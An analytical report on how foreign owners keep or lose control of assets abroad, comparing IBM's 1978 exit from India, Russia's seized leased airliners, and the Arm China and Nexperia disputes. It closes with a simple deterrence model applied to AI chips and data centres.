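IBM replied in April 1976 by offering to split the business. It would reduce its share of the data centres to 40 per cent but keep all of a second company that would export, sell imported computers and maintain them. It also offered Indian organisations its patents, a scientific centre with a large computer, and exports of more than $11 million a year. *From the era of Nehru and Bhabha* describes American embassy messages that also mention a $6 million research grant. In return for keeping control, IBM was promising reinvestment it had previously held back.

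The government turned it down. It had already set up a state firm, the Computer Maintenance Corporation (CMC), to maintain imported computers, so it no longer counted maintenance as advanced technology that could justify foreign ownership. The Department of Electronics still hoped for a settlement when an election in March 1977 brought in a new government, according to The Wire's *George Fernandes and the Infamous IBM Exit*. In July, Prime Minister Morarji Desai told IBM that he would make no exception. George Fernandes, the industry minister, recalled in 2006 that he told IBM's executives to get out after they boasted of refusing similar demands from Charles de Gaulle.

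IBM decided in November to leave, and it closed its Indian operations in the last days of May 1978. Desai told the Rajya Sabha (1977), the upper house of parliament, that IBM had agreed to transfer its spare parts, tools and test equipment to CMC. About 200 employees formed a company that bought the computing centres and the card factory. An engineer recalls on ibm-1401.info that small and medium-sized organisations kept using IBM's old punched-card systems until the mid-1980s.

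India changed the terms after IBM had invested, which is hold-up, but did not seize the business. IBM could refuse because India provided only about 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Giving way might also have encouraged Nigeria and Indonesia, which were making their own demands.

### Why the threat to leave stopped working

IBM had also threatened to leave in 1968, and that time the government let it keep full ownership. Grieco attributes the different result in 1977 to changes in the computer industry and in the Indian state.

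Integrated circuits had made possible minicomputers and then microcomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than IBM's machines. Component makers sold the parts to anyone, so an Indian firm could import them and design its own system without a licence from a computer company. More foreign computer companies were also looking for customers. The British firm ICL agreed to reduce its ownership share to 40 per cent. The American firm Burroughs formed a joint venture with the Indian group Tata after India refused it a wholly owned subsidiary.

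Dataquest's *1976-1985* shows that starting a computer company had become cheap. Hindustan Computers Limited (HCL) began in 1976 with capital of 175,000 rupees, about a fifth of a year's rent for one IBM 1401. The table uses Grieco's figures, as Negandhi and Palia reproduce them. Its last column gives the average time between a foreign model's launch in the United States and its introduction in India.

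| Period | Systems installed | IBM's share | Main Indian suppliers | Delay of foreign models (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–66 | About 42 | 74% | None | 4.4 |
| 1967–72 | About 145 | 73% | ECIL, 3% | 8.3 |
| 1973–77 | About 190 | 3% | ECIL, 40% | 3.7 |
| 1978–80 | About 960 | None | HCL, 41%; DCM, 28%; ECIL, 10% | 2.6 |

The state owned the Electronics Corporation of India Limited (ECIL), and DCM was part of a textile group. IBM installed only six systems between 1973 and 1977, partly because the government had refused the licence for the newer machines. Its threat to stop supplying India had therefore lost most of its force before it left.

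The state had also become better at using its alternatives. In 1971 it put a new Department of Electronics and an Electronics Commission under officials from the atomic energy programme, including an analyst whose unit gathered information about the industry. The department controlled computer imports and funded ECIL. Grieco concludes that some developing countries were learning to bargain with high-technology companies faster than Vernon and his followers had expected. He does not extend this to every host, because India was far from the weakest developing country, but he adds that strong companies mostly invest in the more advanced developing countries.

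Rapid technical change therefore had opposite effects in the two countries: new car models cost more to develop, so fewer companies could supply them, while new components let more firms build computers. Reinvestment protects a contributor only while few others can supply the same thing. Equipment that ages quickly gives the host a chance to change suppliers every few years, while the owner of a copper mine might face that choice once in a generation. For AI, much depends on whether the number of rival chip suppliers grows, as the number of computer makers did, or shrinks.

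### What it cost Indian users

Negandhi and Palia go further than Grieco and conclude that India became self-sufficient in computers and gained advanced technology. Their evidence does not quite support this. The number of installed systems counts a microcomputer the same as a mainframe. The shorter delay applies to foreign computers, and the delay had begun to shrink when India started importing them directly, before IBM left.

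The cost comparison is weaker still. Memory in DCM's 1978 machine cost 6 cents a bit, against 21 cents in the better of two System/360 models, but the IBM design dated from 1965 and memory had since become cheaper everywhere. The figures still fit Grieco's argument that Indian firms could buy the same components as everyone else.

IBM's departure can also be explained with less emphasis on bargaining power. Fernandes had led protests against computers as a trade union leader in the 1960s, and he told The Wire's author that he thought IBM's machines took Indian workers' jobs. A minister with those views might have refused IBM even without a rival supplier. IBM may also have decided to leave earlier, since Dataquest reports that a new manager dismissed a third of its Indian staff in 1976. But the Reserve Bank had set the 40 per cent limit before Fernandes took office, and ICL and Burroughs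 accepted local ownership when IBM would not.

The cost to users is a more serious objection. Until late 1984, an Indian organisation that imported a computer paid a duty of 135 per cent even if nobody in India made a similar machine, which more than doubled the price. In November 1984 the government cut the duty to 60 per cent, lifted its limits on how many computers a firm could make and allowed foreign partners to hold stakes of up to 40 per cent. One aim was to make computers in India at internationally competitive prices, which suggests that Indian users had been paying more.

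*Reassessing FERA* notes that historians have generally taken a negative view of the 1973 law. *Making Electronics in India* (Mistree 2019) links the growth of Indian software to the policy changes of the 1980s and says that software exports grew by 33 per cent a year from 1990. That growth came more than a decade after IBM left and had other causes, including cheap skilled labour, so it is weak evidence of the harm done by IBM's departure.

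The orders Indian organisations placed in the mid-1980s are better evidence. The Oil and Natural Gas Commission bought a large IBM computer, the railways chose IBM machines for their reservation system, and a new national data network ordered three more. CMC, the state firm that had taken over IBM's tools and spare parts, also ordered one. Indian firms had replaced IBM in small computers but not in large ones, where there were fewer suppliers.

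IBM took these orders from outside the country and insisted that it had no plans for an Indian operation. It could sell to India again without investing there. Some of its earlier profits were reportedly still frozen in Indian bank accounts.

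## Leased Western aircraft in Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments stopped aircraft makers from supplying it with parts and service, and Russia kept several hundred foreign-owned jets. Russian airlines have since had to run most of their aircraft without the makers' support. Indian users of IBM computers never had to do this, because IBM handed its spare parts, tools and test equipment to a state company when it left India. Flight-tracking services follow airliners every day, so outsiders can see roughly how long the seized jets have lasted.

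### Who owned the planes

Airlines rent many of their planes from leasing companies, or lessors. The lessor buys the plane, and the airline flies, maintains and insures it during a lease of several years. According to *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the English High Court's judgment on the owners' insurance, lessors from the EU, Britain and the United States owned 84 of the 108 planes at S7, Russia's biggest private airline, and 50 of the 53 at Ural Airlines. State-controlled Aeroflot rented only 29 of its 183 planes from them. Lessors from Russia and other countries owned most of the rest.

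Estimates of how many planes Russia kept vary with what is counted. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said that foreign owners had demanded 595 planes back and recovered 75, which leaves about 520. In March 2022 he had said that almost 800 planes had been moved to the Russian register, but that figure probably includes Russian-owned planes that had been registered abroad. A Finnish pilots' representative put the number of stolen planes at about 400. *Seized but Not Lost*, by the credit-rating agency KBRA, values the planes that Russia kept at about $10 billion.

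### Sanctions and seizure

The United States restricted exports of aircraft and parts to Russia on 24 February, the day of the invasion. The EU banned new supplies from 26 February and gave lessors until 28 March to end existing leases. Britain followed on 1 March without a grace period. Lessors cancelled their contracts and told the airlines to fly the planes out. Some airlines complied, and some owners stopped their planes at foreign airports. AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, held one plane in Turkey but failed to hold another in the Dominican Republic, and that plane flew back to Russia.

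On 5 March Russia's aviation regulator advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered leased planes abroad. The government banned the export of aircraft from 10 March. On 12 March Bermuda, where many of the leased planes were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates. A law signed on 14 March let Russia certify the planes as fit to fly. Under rules adopted on 19 March, airlines could put a plane on the Russian register without its owner's consent.

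Savelyev told a parliamentary committee that month that the planes would not return from servicing in the West because "we took someone else's property". In June he denied that Russia had expropriated anything, on the grounds that the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into restricted accounts. Savelyev organised the seizure, and his earlier statement, made to allies, is probably the more candid.

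Western governments had already cut off the makers' support before Russia seized the planes, so the threat of losing it could not deter the seizure. Returning the planes would not have restored the supply of parts while the war went on, and Russia would have lost much of its domestic air network. The case is therefore better evidence of how much losing support hurts than of whether the threat deters a host that still has something to lose. The lessors themselves had little support to withdraw, since Airbus, Boeing, the engine makers and independent workshops provided the upkeep.

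Russia did give back some planes it could not use. S7 spent eight months getting permission to return two Boeing 737 MAX jets, a type Russia did not allow to fly.

### What an airliner needs from its maker

Regulators let an airliner fly only if its operator inspects it on schedule and fits approved parts. An approved manufacturer knows how many flight hours a part should last. An airline that fits an unapproved copy cannot be sure how long it will last, as the aviation professor Stephen Wright explains in *Kyllä, me väärensimme*, a report by the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset.

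Engines are the hardest part to look after. The metal discs that hold the blades spin so fast that a broken one can tear through the fuselage, so airlines must replace them after a set number of flights even if they look sound. Workshops need the maker's manuals and special tools to take the engine apart and replace the discs. The airline also needs software updates, a new navigation database every 28 days and repair instructions for faults the maker learns of in the same model elsewhere, which the airline would otherwise have to discover on its own planes.

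Older aircraft are easier to keep flying without the manufacturer's support. Thousands of earlier Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s are in service worldwide, and many independent firms repair them or sell used parts. The A320neo, which entered service in 2016, has newer engines that far fewer workshops can overhaul.

### Smuggled and stripped parts

Lufthansa Technik, a German maintenance company that Russian airlines had relied on, suspended sales to Russia on 28 February 2022. By mid-2022 some airlines were taking parts from their own planes to repair others, according to industry sources in Reuters' 2023 investigation *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air*. Stripping planes is quick and needs no foreign supplier, but each plane provides only one set of parts, and some of those are as worn as the ones they replace.

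Smuggling soon supplied many more parts. Swanson and Chokshi (2023), in *U.S.-made technology is flowing to Russian airlines, despite sanctions*, used Russian customs data to trace thousands of shipments of aircraft parts in 2022. Reuters found that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts were sent to Russian airlines and their maintenance units between May 2022 and June 2023, through middlemen in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan. The total excludes parts sent to other Russian companies.

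One Ural Airlines Airbus stopped flying on 14 November 2022. Three days later an American navigation device worth over $250,000 arrived for it, and on 24 November the plane was back in service. The device dated from 2008 and had already flown on other aircraft, including one in Saudi Arabia. A Tajik civil engineering company had shipped Ural a device of the same type that July. Oleg Panteleev, who runs an aviation think-tank in Moscow, told Reuters that the airlines had "solved the problem" and that prices and delivery times had fallen after six to nine months. The American government said its controls had severely affected Russian aviation. Both had reasons to make these claims, but the number of planes still flying in 2023 fits Panteleev's account better.

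Smuggling works less well for engine overhauls, which need a workshop as well as parts. Ural Airlines plans to dismantle, inspect and rebuild its A320s itself to extend their lives beyond 96,000 flight hours. Airbus has not certified the work, according to Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät*, a Finnish report from March 2026.

### How many planes kept flying

In June 2022 the Russian government planned for at least 70 per cent of the foreign-made fleet to be working at the end of 2025. President Vladimir Putin was less sure that September, asking how long Russia would keep flying the planes: "one year, two, three?" In May 2023 Russian airlines still had 541 Western planes in service or maintenance, about as many as before the war, excluding those that owners had recovered. Two years later most of the 147 planes in the English court case were still carrying passengers, according to 4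 Pump Court (2025), a London barristers' chambers.

The passenger totals below are rounded official figures. They also reflect the closure of airports in southern Russia, which Savelyev said had reduced traffic by about 19 million passengers in 2022.

| Year | Passengers (millions) | State of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | Full Western support |
| 2022 | 95 | 75 to 78 planes lost abroad; some airlines strip planes for parts |
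| 2023 | 105 | 541 Western planes in service or maintenance in May |
| 2024 | 112 | About half of the 65 or so A320neo-family jets idle by October, according to press reports |
| 2025 | 109 | Most of the 147 planes in the court case still flying in June |
| 2026 | | Fewer than 60 of 93 wide-body jets in use in February; 130 of 673 planes of all types idle in June |

The last count is the most useful because the Russian business newspaper Kommersant made it from flight-tracking data rather than taking it from the government. Its *Великий почин* (2026) found 19.3 per cent of the planes at the 11 largest airlines idle for technical reasons, compared with about 10 per cent in a normal summer. Info.sk's *Rusko* gives the breakdown. The Aeroflot group had 37 of its 349 planes idle, and the other eight airlines had 93 of 322. S7 had 33 of 104 idle, all but one from the A320neo family. Ural had 10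 of 51 idle, including every A321neo it owned.

Of the 161 planes that S7 and Ural had in early 2022, 112 or their equivalent (about 70 per cent) were flying in June 2026. The government's forecast was therefore roughly right for the two airlines that depended most on Western lessors. The number of wide-body jets, which airlines use on long routes, fell faster than forecast. In 2022 the transport ministry expected 52 to be left by 2030, but the number in use was already close to that in early 2026.

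Some jets are idle for reasons other than lost support. Many of S7's A320neos use Pratt & Whitney engines. In 2023 the company disclosed a metal defect in these engines, which has grounded hundreds of planes in countries with full support. The count also includes Russian-made aircraft, though most of these need some Western parts.

If it is normal for 10 per cent of planes to be idle, the airlines in Kommersant's count had lost about a tenth of their usable planes in a little over four years, or 2.5 per cent a year. On the same assumption, the rate was about 5.5 per cent a year for the eight airlines outside the Aeroflot group and about 8 per cent for wide-body jets. At these rates, in the model of seizure, a patient host that runs the assets at 80 per cent of the contributors' productivity would need between 44 and 64 per cent of the yield to choose not to seize the planes. The seized fleet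 aged much more like the durable factory in the example than like the fast-depreciating equipment, though it would certainly have aged faster without smuggled parts.

Russian aviation experts told reporters in June that having a fifth of the fleet grounded was a fairly good result after years of sanctions, but they expect airlines to retire planes faster from 2027. Russia has few replacements, and in 2025 its manufacturers delivered one of the 15 airliners they had planned. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reports that in October Moscow asked to rent Vietnamese aircraft with their crews and maintenance. The planes would be Airbuses or Boeings, so Vietnamese airlines that agreed would risk American sanctions.

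### Safety and cost

Planes can keep flying because airlines skip maintenance that should have kept the planes on the ground. Vladimir Kovalsky, head of Russia's aviation inspectorate, said in February 2026 that more than 480 aircraft had been grounded for some period between 2023 and 2025 until airlines fixed their faults. Russia has 1,088 commercial aircraft. Kovalsky also said that airlines falsified maintenance records and then argued that this endangered no one. The inspectorate has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own industry's problems, though it may want to look strict.

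Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper critical of the Kremlin, and a channel that collects incident reports estimated that incidents in 2025 could reach four times the 2024 number. That estimate depends heavily on how many incidents people reported each year. Fatal crashes are harder to miss, and no Western jet flown by a Russian airline seems to have had one between 2022 and 2025. The deadliest crash of a Russian airline's plane in those years, which killed 48 people in July 2025, involved a Soviet-built An-24. Four years is a short time to judge the risk of fatal crashes, which are rare, especially if airlines have been postponing work on parts that wear out slowly.

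The imported parts that Reuters traced cost Russian airlines about $1.9 million a year for each Western plane. That was most of the rent for a used single-aisle jet at the time, roughly $2.5 million a year, though the airlines would have bought some of these parts anyway. The state also gave the industry 174 billion roubles in 2022, about $2.5 billion. It paid most of this according to how far airlines carried their passengers, because it feared that airlines given cash outright would park or sell their planes.

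### How the owners recovered their money

The Russian government set aside about 300 billion roubles, roughly $4 billion, to buy planes from foreign lessors. Sanctions prevented such deals until August 2023, when Western governments began allowing some lessors to settle with the airlines and a Russian insurer. AerCap received $1.30 billion in six settlements that year, and Dubai Aerospace Enterprise, another large lessor, received $119 million for its planes at Aeroflot. Russia already had the planes, so it probably paid to clear the foreign claims on them, which would let them fly abroad without the risk of a former owner having them detained.

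Lessors recovered more from their own insurers. Six groups of claims, covering 147 aircraft and 16 engines, reached the High Court in London. Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the court's summary, values them at over $4.5 billion. Each owner had one policy for ordinary risks and another for war and government seizure, and each set of insurers argued that the other was liable. Mr Justice Butcher ruled in June 2025 that the export ban of 10 March 2022 had caused the loss, so the war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap's claim was therefore subject to the $1.2 billion limit on its war cover. Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025) puts its award at about $1 billion. Butcher later refused the war-risk insurers permission to appeal, according to Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute*.

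AerCap has recovered about $3 billion in total since 2023, according to its results in Stockwatch (2026). Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss* (2026) reports that this is more than the company initially set aside for the loss. Recoveries continued in 2026, when a Russian airline and its insurer paid AerCap $28 million for two planes, according to The Currency's *From Russia with love*.

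Lessors may not be able to buy war cover as cheaply again. The insurers calculated that AerCap had paid the equivalent of $1,868 a year for $100 million of war cover on planes in its customers' hands, while a policy written specifically for failure to repossess would have cost $900,000. They argued that this price difference showed the cheaper policy could not cover what had happened, but they lost. Payouts from Western insurers cost the Russian government nothing, so they compensate owners without making seizure less attractive.

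### Upkeep and obsolescence

Airliners wear out much faster than they become outdated. The A320neo burns roughly 15 to 20 per cent less fuel than the original A320, an improvement that took Airbus 28 years. The older plane flies from Moscow to Yekaterinburg just as quickly, and no Western airline competes on the route. Russia has therefore suffered mostly from the lack of maintenance and, so far, hardly at all from the lack of newer models.

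AI chips are almost the reverse of aircraft, because they need little maintenance but newer chips soon overtake them. Their cooling fans and pumps are among the few moving parts, and an owner can use spares to replace the perhaps one in ten chips that fails each year. A government that used seized chips only for its own administration would be in Russia's position, with less maintenance to do. A company that used them to sell AI services would have to smuggle in new chips, because spare parts would not make the old ones competitive.

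A data centre's liquid cooling, power equipment and high-speed networks resemble aircraft engines more than its chips do, because they need specialists, spare parts and sometimes the maker's software. Russia's experience suggests that the newest equipment would fail first, since old A320s kept flying with second-hand parts while every A321neo at Ural Airlines stood idle. An older, air-cooled hall of A100s might therefore outlast a new hall of Blackwell racks under an embargo, even though the new hall would be worth far more when seized.

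## Arm China and Nexperia

In the disputes over the chip companies Arm China and Nexperia, each side held something the other needed. In Russia, by contrast, Western governments cut off the airlines, and the planes' owners had little of their own to withhold. Arm China's chief executive ran the company for almost two years after being dismissed, while the British company Arm kept the designs the business depended on. When Nexperia split in October 2025, each half lost a stage of production that the other controlled.

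### The chief executive who kept the seal

Arm, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought in 2016, designs processors but does not make chips. Chip companies pay it a fee for a design and then a royalty on every chip they sell. In 2018 Arm sold 51 per cent of its Chinese subsidiary for $775 million to a group of investors that included Hopu, a Chinese private equity firm. The resulting joint venture, Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs in mainland China and also developed some processors of its own.

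In June 2020 the venture's board voted seven to one to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu. Arm and Hopu accused him of undisclosed conflicts of interest, reportedly involving an investment fund he had set up. Wu denied wrongdoing. He was the venture's legal representative, the person registered with Chinese authorities to act for the company. He also held its official seal, the stamp that validates contracts, bank instructions and registration forms. The board could not register a successor without the seal, so Wu kept running the company and dismissed managers who sided with the board.

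The owners had voted correctly but still had no control, because in practice control required the company's stamp and an entry in a local register. Wu and companies linked to him also challenged his removal in court, which gave officials a reason to wait.

### Whether Arm held back its designs

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, claimed in August 2021 that Arm had stopped passing new designs to Arm China, and that the newest one the venture had was the Cortex-A77, a phone processor from 2019. Other outlets repeated the claim, but Arm does not seem to have confirmed it, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In October 2021 the Chinese internet company Alibaba unveiled a server processor based on Armv9, a generation of designs that Arm had launched that March. Alibaba may have arranged its licence before the dispute. But according to Arm's 2023 listing prospectus, about 18 per cent of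 Arm's revenue in the year to March 2022 came from Arm China. Arm may have held back particular designs, but it evidently didn't end the relationship.

Government export controls were a clearer limit. In December 2022, after Wu had lost control of Arm China, the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not sell its fastest server designs to Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

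A complete stop would have hurt the venture slowly. According to the prospectus, about 46 per cent of Arm's royalty income in the year to March 2023 came from products released between 1990 and 2012. Washing machines and card readers do not need the latest phone processor, and Chinese companies that already had licences could go on making chips under them. Companies designing new phone or server chips would have been affected first, though many Chinese phones use chips from Qualcomm or MediaTek, which get their designs from Arm outside China.

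Arm also had reasons not to try. It would have lost a large part of its own income and encouraged Chinese companies to move to RISC-V, a free alternative to its technology. From September 2020, SoftBank was also trying to sell Arm to Nvidia, which required Chinese regulators' approval.

The sale collapsed in February 2022, and SoftBank decided to list Arm on the stock market instead. Listing Arm was awkward because it owned nearly half of a venture whose accounts it could not check. In March Arm moved its stake to a company that SoftBank controlled and kept an indirect interest of just under 5 per cent. At the end of April the authorities in Shenzhen registered Liu Renchen, who had ties to the city's government, as the venture's new legal representative. Liu became joint chief executive with Eric Chen, an investment manager at SoftBank. Wu's supporters protested on the venture's social media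 account, but Wu could no longer sign for the venture.

The board therefore regained control through a local registry, almost 23 months after its vote, and any pressure from withheld designs seems to have mattered little. But Arm's prospectus warns that neither Arm nor SoftBank runs the venture, which had sometimes paid late. In the year to March 2023, Arm China was still Arm's largest customer, with about 24 per cent of revenue.

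### The Dutch intervention

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, was once part of Philips. It makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that control electric current in cars and industrial equipment. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) puts the company's output at more than 110 billion products a year. Nexperia's revenue is about $2 billion, or less than two cents per product.

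In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, described how Nexperia makes its chips. The company's factories in Germany and Britain make most of its wafers, the silicon discs that each hold thousands of chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips, so neither stage can work without the other.

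On 30 September 2025 Karremans used the Goods Availability Act to give himself a one-year veto over transfers of Nexperia's equipment, technology and other assets. He said Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, was moving money, equipment and knowledge to a foreign company that Zhang controlled, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites afterwards. Karremans wanted to keep Europe and Asia dependent on each other because he thought this made supply safer for European industry. The order allowed ordinary production and exports to continue, which suggests he did not expect a stoppage.

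The next day some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, for an inquiry. The court suspended Zhang as a director, appointed another director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. In its October judgment, the court described orders of up to $200 million in 2025 from Zhang's own wafer factory in Shanghai, when Nexperia needed only $70 million to $80 million worth of wafers.

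American pressure also played a part. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted on the blog Law in Action, American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to stay off a trade blacklist. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company, and Wingtech had been on the list since December 2024. Karremans denied acting under foreign pressure.

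Wingtech calls the result an expropriation, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* disagrees, explaining that the shares still belong to a Wingtech subsidiary, which has lost only its majority of the votes for the length of the proceedings. Still, an owner that cannot use its votes has lost control against its will, which is what matters to anyone deciding whether to invest. The case differs from Venezuela's because Nexperia's own directors had asked the court to step in over alleged self-dealing.

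### Both halves stop the other

China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. The ban affected Nexperia's largest packaging plant, in Dongguan. The head of Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary said about 70 per cent of the company's shipments came from there, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

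The Chinese subsidiary's managers soon stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen and began selling to customers in China independently. On 26 October headquarters stopped sending the subsidiary wafers, saying it had not paid. Headquarters now had wafers but could use only about 30 per cent of its former packaging capacity, in Malaysia and the Philippines. The subsidiary had the big packaging plant and a stock of wafers but was receiving no more from Europe.

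The export ban hurt carmakers within weeks. Honda stopped its factory in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the ban began, and cut production in the United States and Canada. In early November it told investors that the shortage would cost it about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen of operating profit in that financial year. That is roughly $1 billion, or half of Nexperia's annual revenue. Nissan expected to lose 25 billion yen, and the German supplier Bosch cut some factory workers' hours. Honda announced more stoppages in Japan and China around the New Year, weeks after the ban had been relaxed.

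China could do harm faster by halting exports, and most of the damage fell on companies outside the dispute. Their governments wanted chip supplies restored, and European officials were soon in almost daily talks about Nexperia. On 1 November the United States and China announced that exports would resume, with customers applying for exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, because licences were coming through.

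The wafer stoppage outlasted the export ban because the Chinese managers still did not answer to Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen after the ban was lifted. Nexperia has treated its five Chinese subsidiaries as lost since 1 October 2025. Losing control of them led to $1.18 billion of one-off charges in its 2025 accounts, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech reported a net loss of 8.7 billion yuan for 2025 after an 8.95 billion yuan accounting loss on its investment in Nexperia, according to The Standard's *Nexperia says it is not trying to harm Wingtech shareholders* (2026).

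### Scarcity of old chips

Nexperia's products were what Karremans called "legacy" chips, the industry's term for simple parts made with older processes. Honda's assembly line needed the parts its engineers had already approved, so a better transistor would not have restarted it. Carmakers test each component before they use it, and approving a replacement can take months. In 2025 Nexperia had only 9.8 per cent of the markets it sells in, but losing much of that supply at short notice was enough to stop factories.

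Rivals had little spare capacity to fill the gap, and a year later they had less. In a November 2026 interview in CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain*, Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said his company was "totally oversubscribed". He said some competitors had moved production from basic chips to parts for AI data centres, after years of low investment in the older technology. Tilger gains from telling customers that chips are scarce, but the head of STMicroelectronics, a larger rival, complained of the same bottlenecks.

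The claim about AI assets is that whoever seizes them will need the contributors again because the assets go out of date. Nexperia's wafers and packaged parts, by contrast, were valuable because customers needed exactly the same parts every week and nobody could make enough of them. The threat to withhold them worked quickly because a factory uses up its stock of a two-cent part within weeks, not because the parts were becoming obsolete.

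### Building the missing half

Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025. It worked with Chinese manufacturers on 12-inch wafers, which each yield 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as eight-inch ones, and presented the new products in Shanghai on 23 August 2026. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) describes this as mass production less than 11 months after the cut-off. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) repeats the company's count of 330 days, which starts in late September 2025, around the time of the Dutch order and a month before headquarters stopped supplying wafers.

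"Mass production" probably overstates the subsidiary's progress. Its head told Yicai Global in September that it had reached "risk production", the trial stage before full volume, in July and August. He expected the three main product lines to have a complete Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. In November its chief executive, John Chang, said the local chain now ran from design to manufacture, though the company was still moving existing products to it. He also said that delivery times for some parts had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). These claims all come from the subsidiary, which wants customers to believe that it can manage alone. People in the industry told Yicai Global that rivals had probably taken some of its customers.

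The Chinese half may end up in a stronger position than before. Its new wafers are cheaper per chip, and it cut the price of some products in August while competitors were raising theirs. If so, the cut-off will have helped it operate without Europe, which Karremans stepped in to prevent.

Headquarters has been slower to replace Dongguan. It is enlarging its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines and paying outside companies for extra capacity. Nexperia (2026) reported revenue of $300.3 million for the first quarter, about 42 per cent below its quarterly average in 2024, partly because its accounts now leave out the Chinese subsidiaries. It still made a profit, and it announced a partnership with Polar Semiconductor, an American wafer manufacturer.

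### Two courts

On 11 February 2026 (the date given by the law firm CMS), the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It acknowledged that the company had split after the court's first measures and that the split had seriously endangered deliveries to customers.

Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. The court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets in August. Nexperia (2026) responded that the freeze affected only Chinese businesses it had not controlled since October 2025. A Chinese court could punish Nexperia's headquarters only through assets in China, and headquarters had already lost control of those.

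In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese subsidiaries in Amsterdam, alleging, among other things, that they had built a separate supply chain that competed with Nexperia. Wingtech put the claim at $2 billion. It also disclosed that the court-appointed managers had proposed a settlement, which ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026) calls the "two circles" plan. Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations, and outside investors would take a majority of everything else. *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that Wingtech would have kept a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech refused the plan, which would have made the division of October 2025 permanent and given each side ownership of roughly what it already held.

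The two courts then issued contradictory orders. On 2 November the Dongguan court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to enforce that order and to withdraw the claims it had filed in May, with penalties of up to €300 million. It also forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* reports that Wingtech plans to appeal in the Netherlands and says the ruling has no effect in China. Wingtech may be right about the ruling's effect in China.

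By the end of November 2026, 14 months after the Dutch order, neither side had recovered the half of Nexperia it had lost. Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of the year fell 93 per cent from a year earlier. That figure exaggerates the harm, because Wingtech no longer counts Nexperia's sales and had also been selling its phone-assembly business.

### How soon a cut-off hurts

| What the other side lacked | Who withheld it | First visible harm | Substitutes |
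|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's newer designs, 2020–22 (unconfirmed) | Arm | None in 23 months | Older designs and the venture's own processors |
| Chips packaged in Dongguan, from 4 October 2025 | Chinese government | Car factories stopped after 24 days | Plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, still short of capacity in late 2026 |
| European wafers, from 26 October 2025 | Nexperia's headquarters | Delayed by existing stocks | Chinese wafers, in trial production after about nine months |

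How soon a cut-off hurt depended on how quickly the other side used up what it had. Arm's designs are instructions that a licensee can use for years without another delivery, whereas a car factory uses up chips every day.

The earlier model of seizure covers only assets that age, which give the seizer the most income at the start and less every year. Half a production chain, by contrast, earns little until its holder finds or builds the other half. Suppose the seizer gets nothing for T years and then a steady income at productivity f, with no ageing. That income is worth f·e^(−rT)/r today, so the smallest share of the yield that deters the host from seizing is f·e^(−rT). The table gives that share, in per cent, for f = 0.8, ignoring the cost of building the missing half.

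| What the host would seize | Patient host (r = 0.10) | Impatient host (r = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete asset that loses 35% of its output a year | 18 | 47 |
| Half a chain, one year to replace the rest | 72 | 49 |
| Half a chain, three years to replace the rest | 59 | 18 |

Fast ageing deters a patient host more than an impatient one, because the losses from seizing the asset come later. Keeping an essential part elsewhere has the opposite effect, because the losses come at the start. If replacing that part takes three years, an impatient host will leave the asset alone for 18 per cent of the yield, while a patient one wants 59 per cent. A contributor that fears a government facing an election or a war therefore gets more protection from keeping an essential part elsewhere than from supplying equipment that ages fast.

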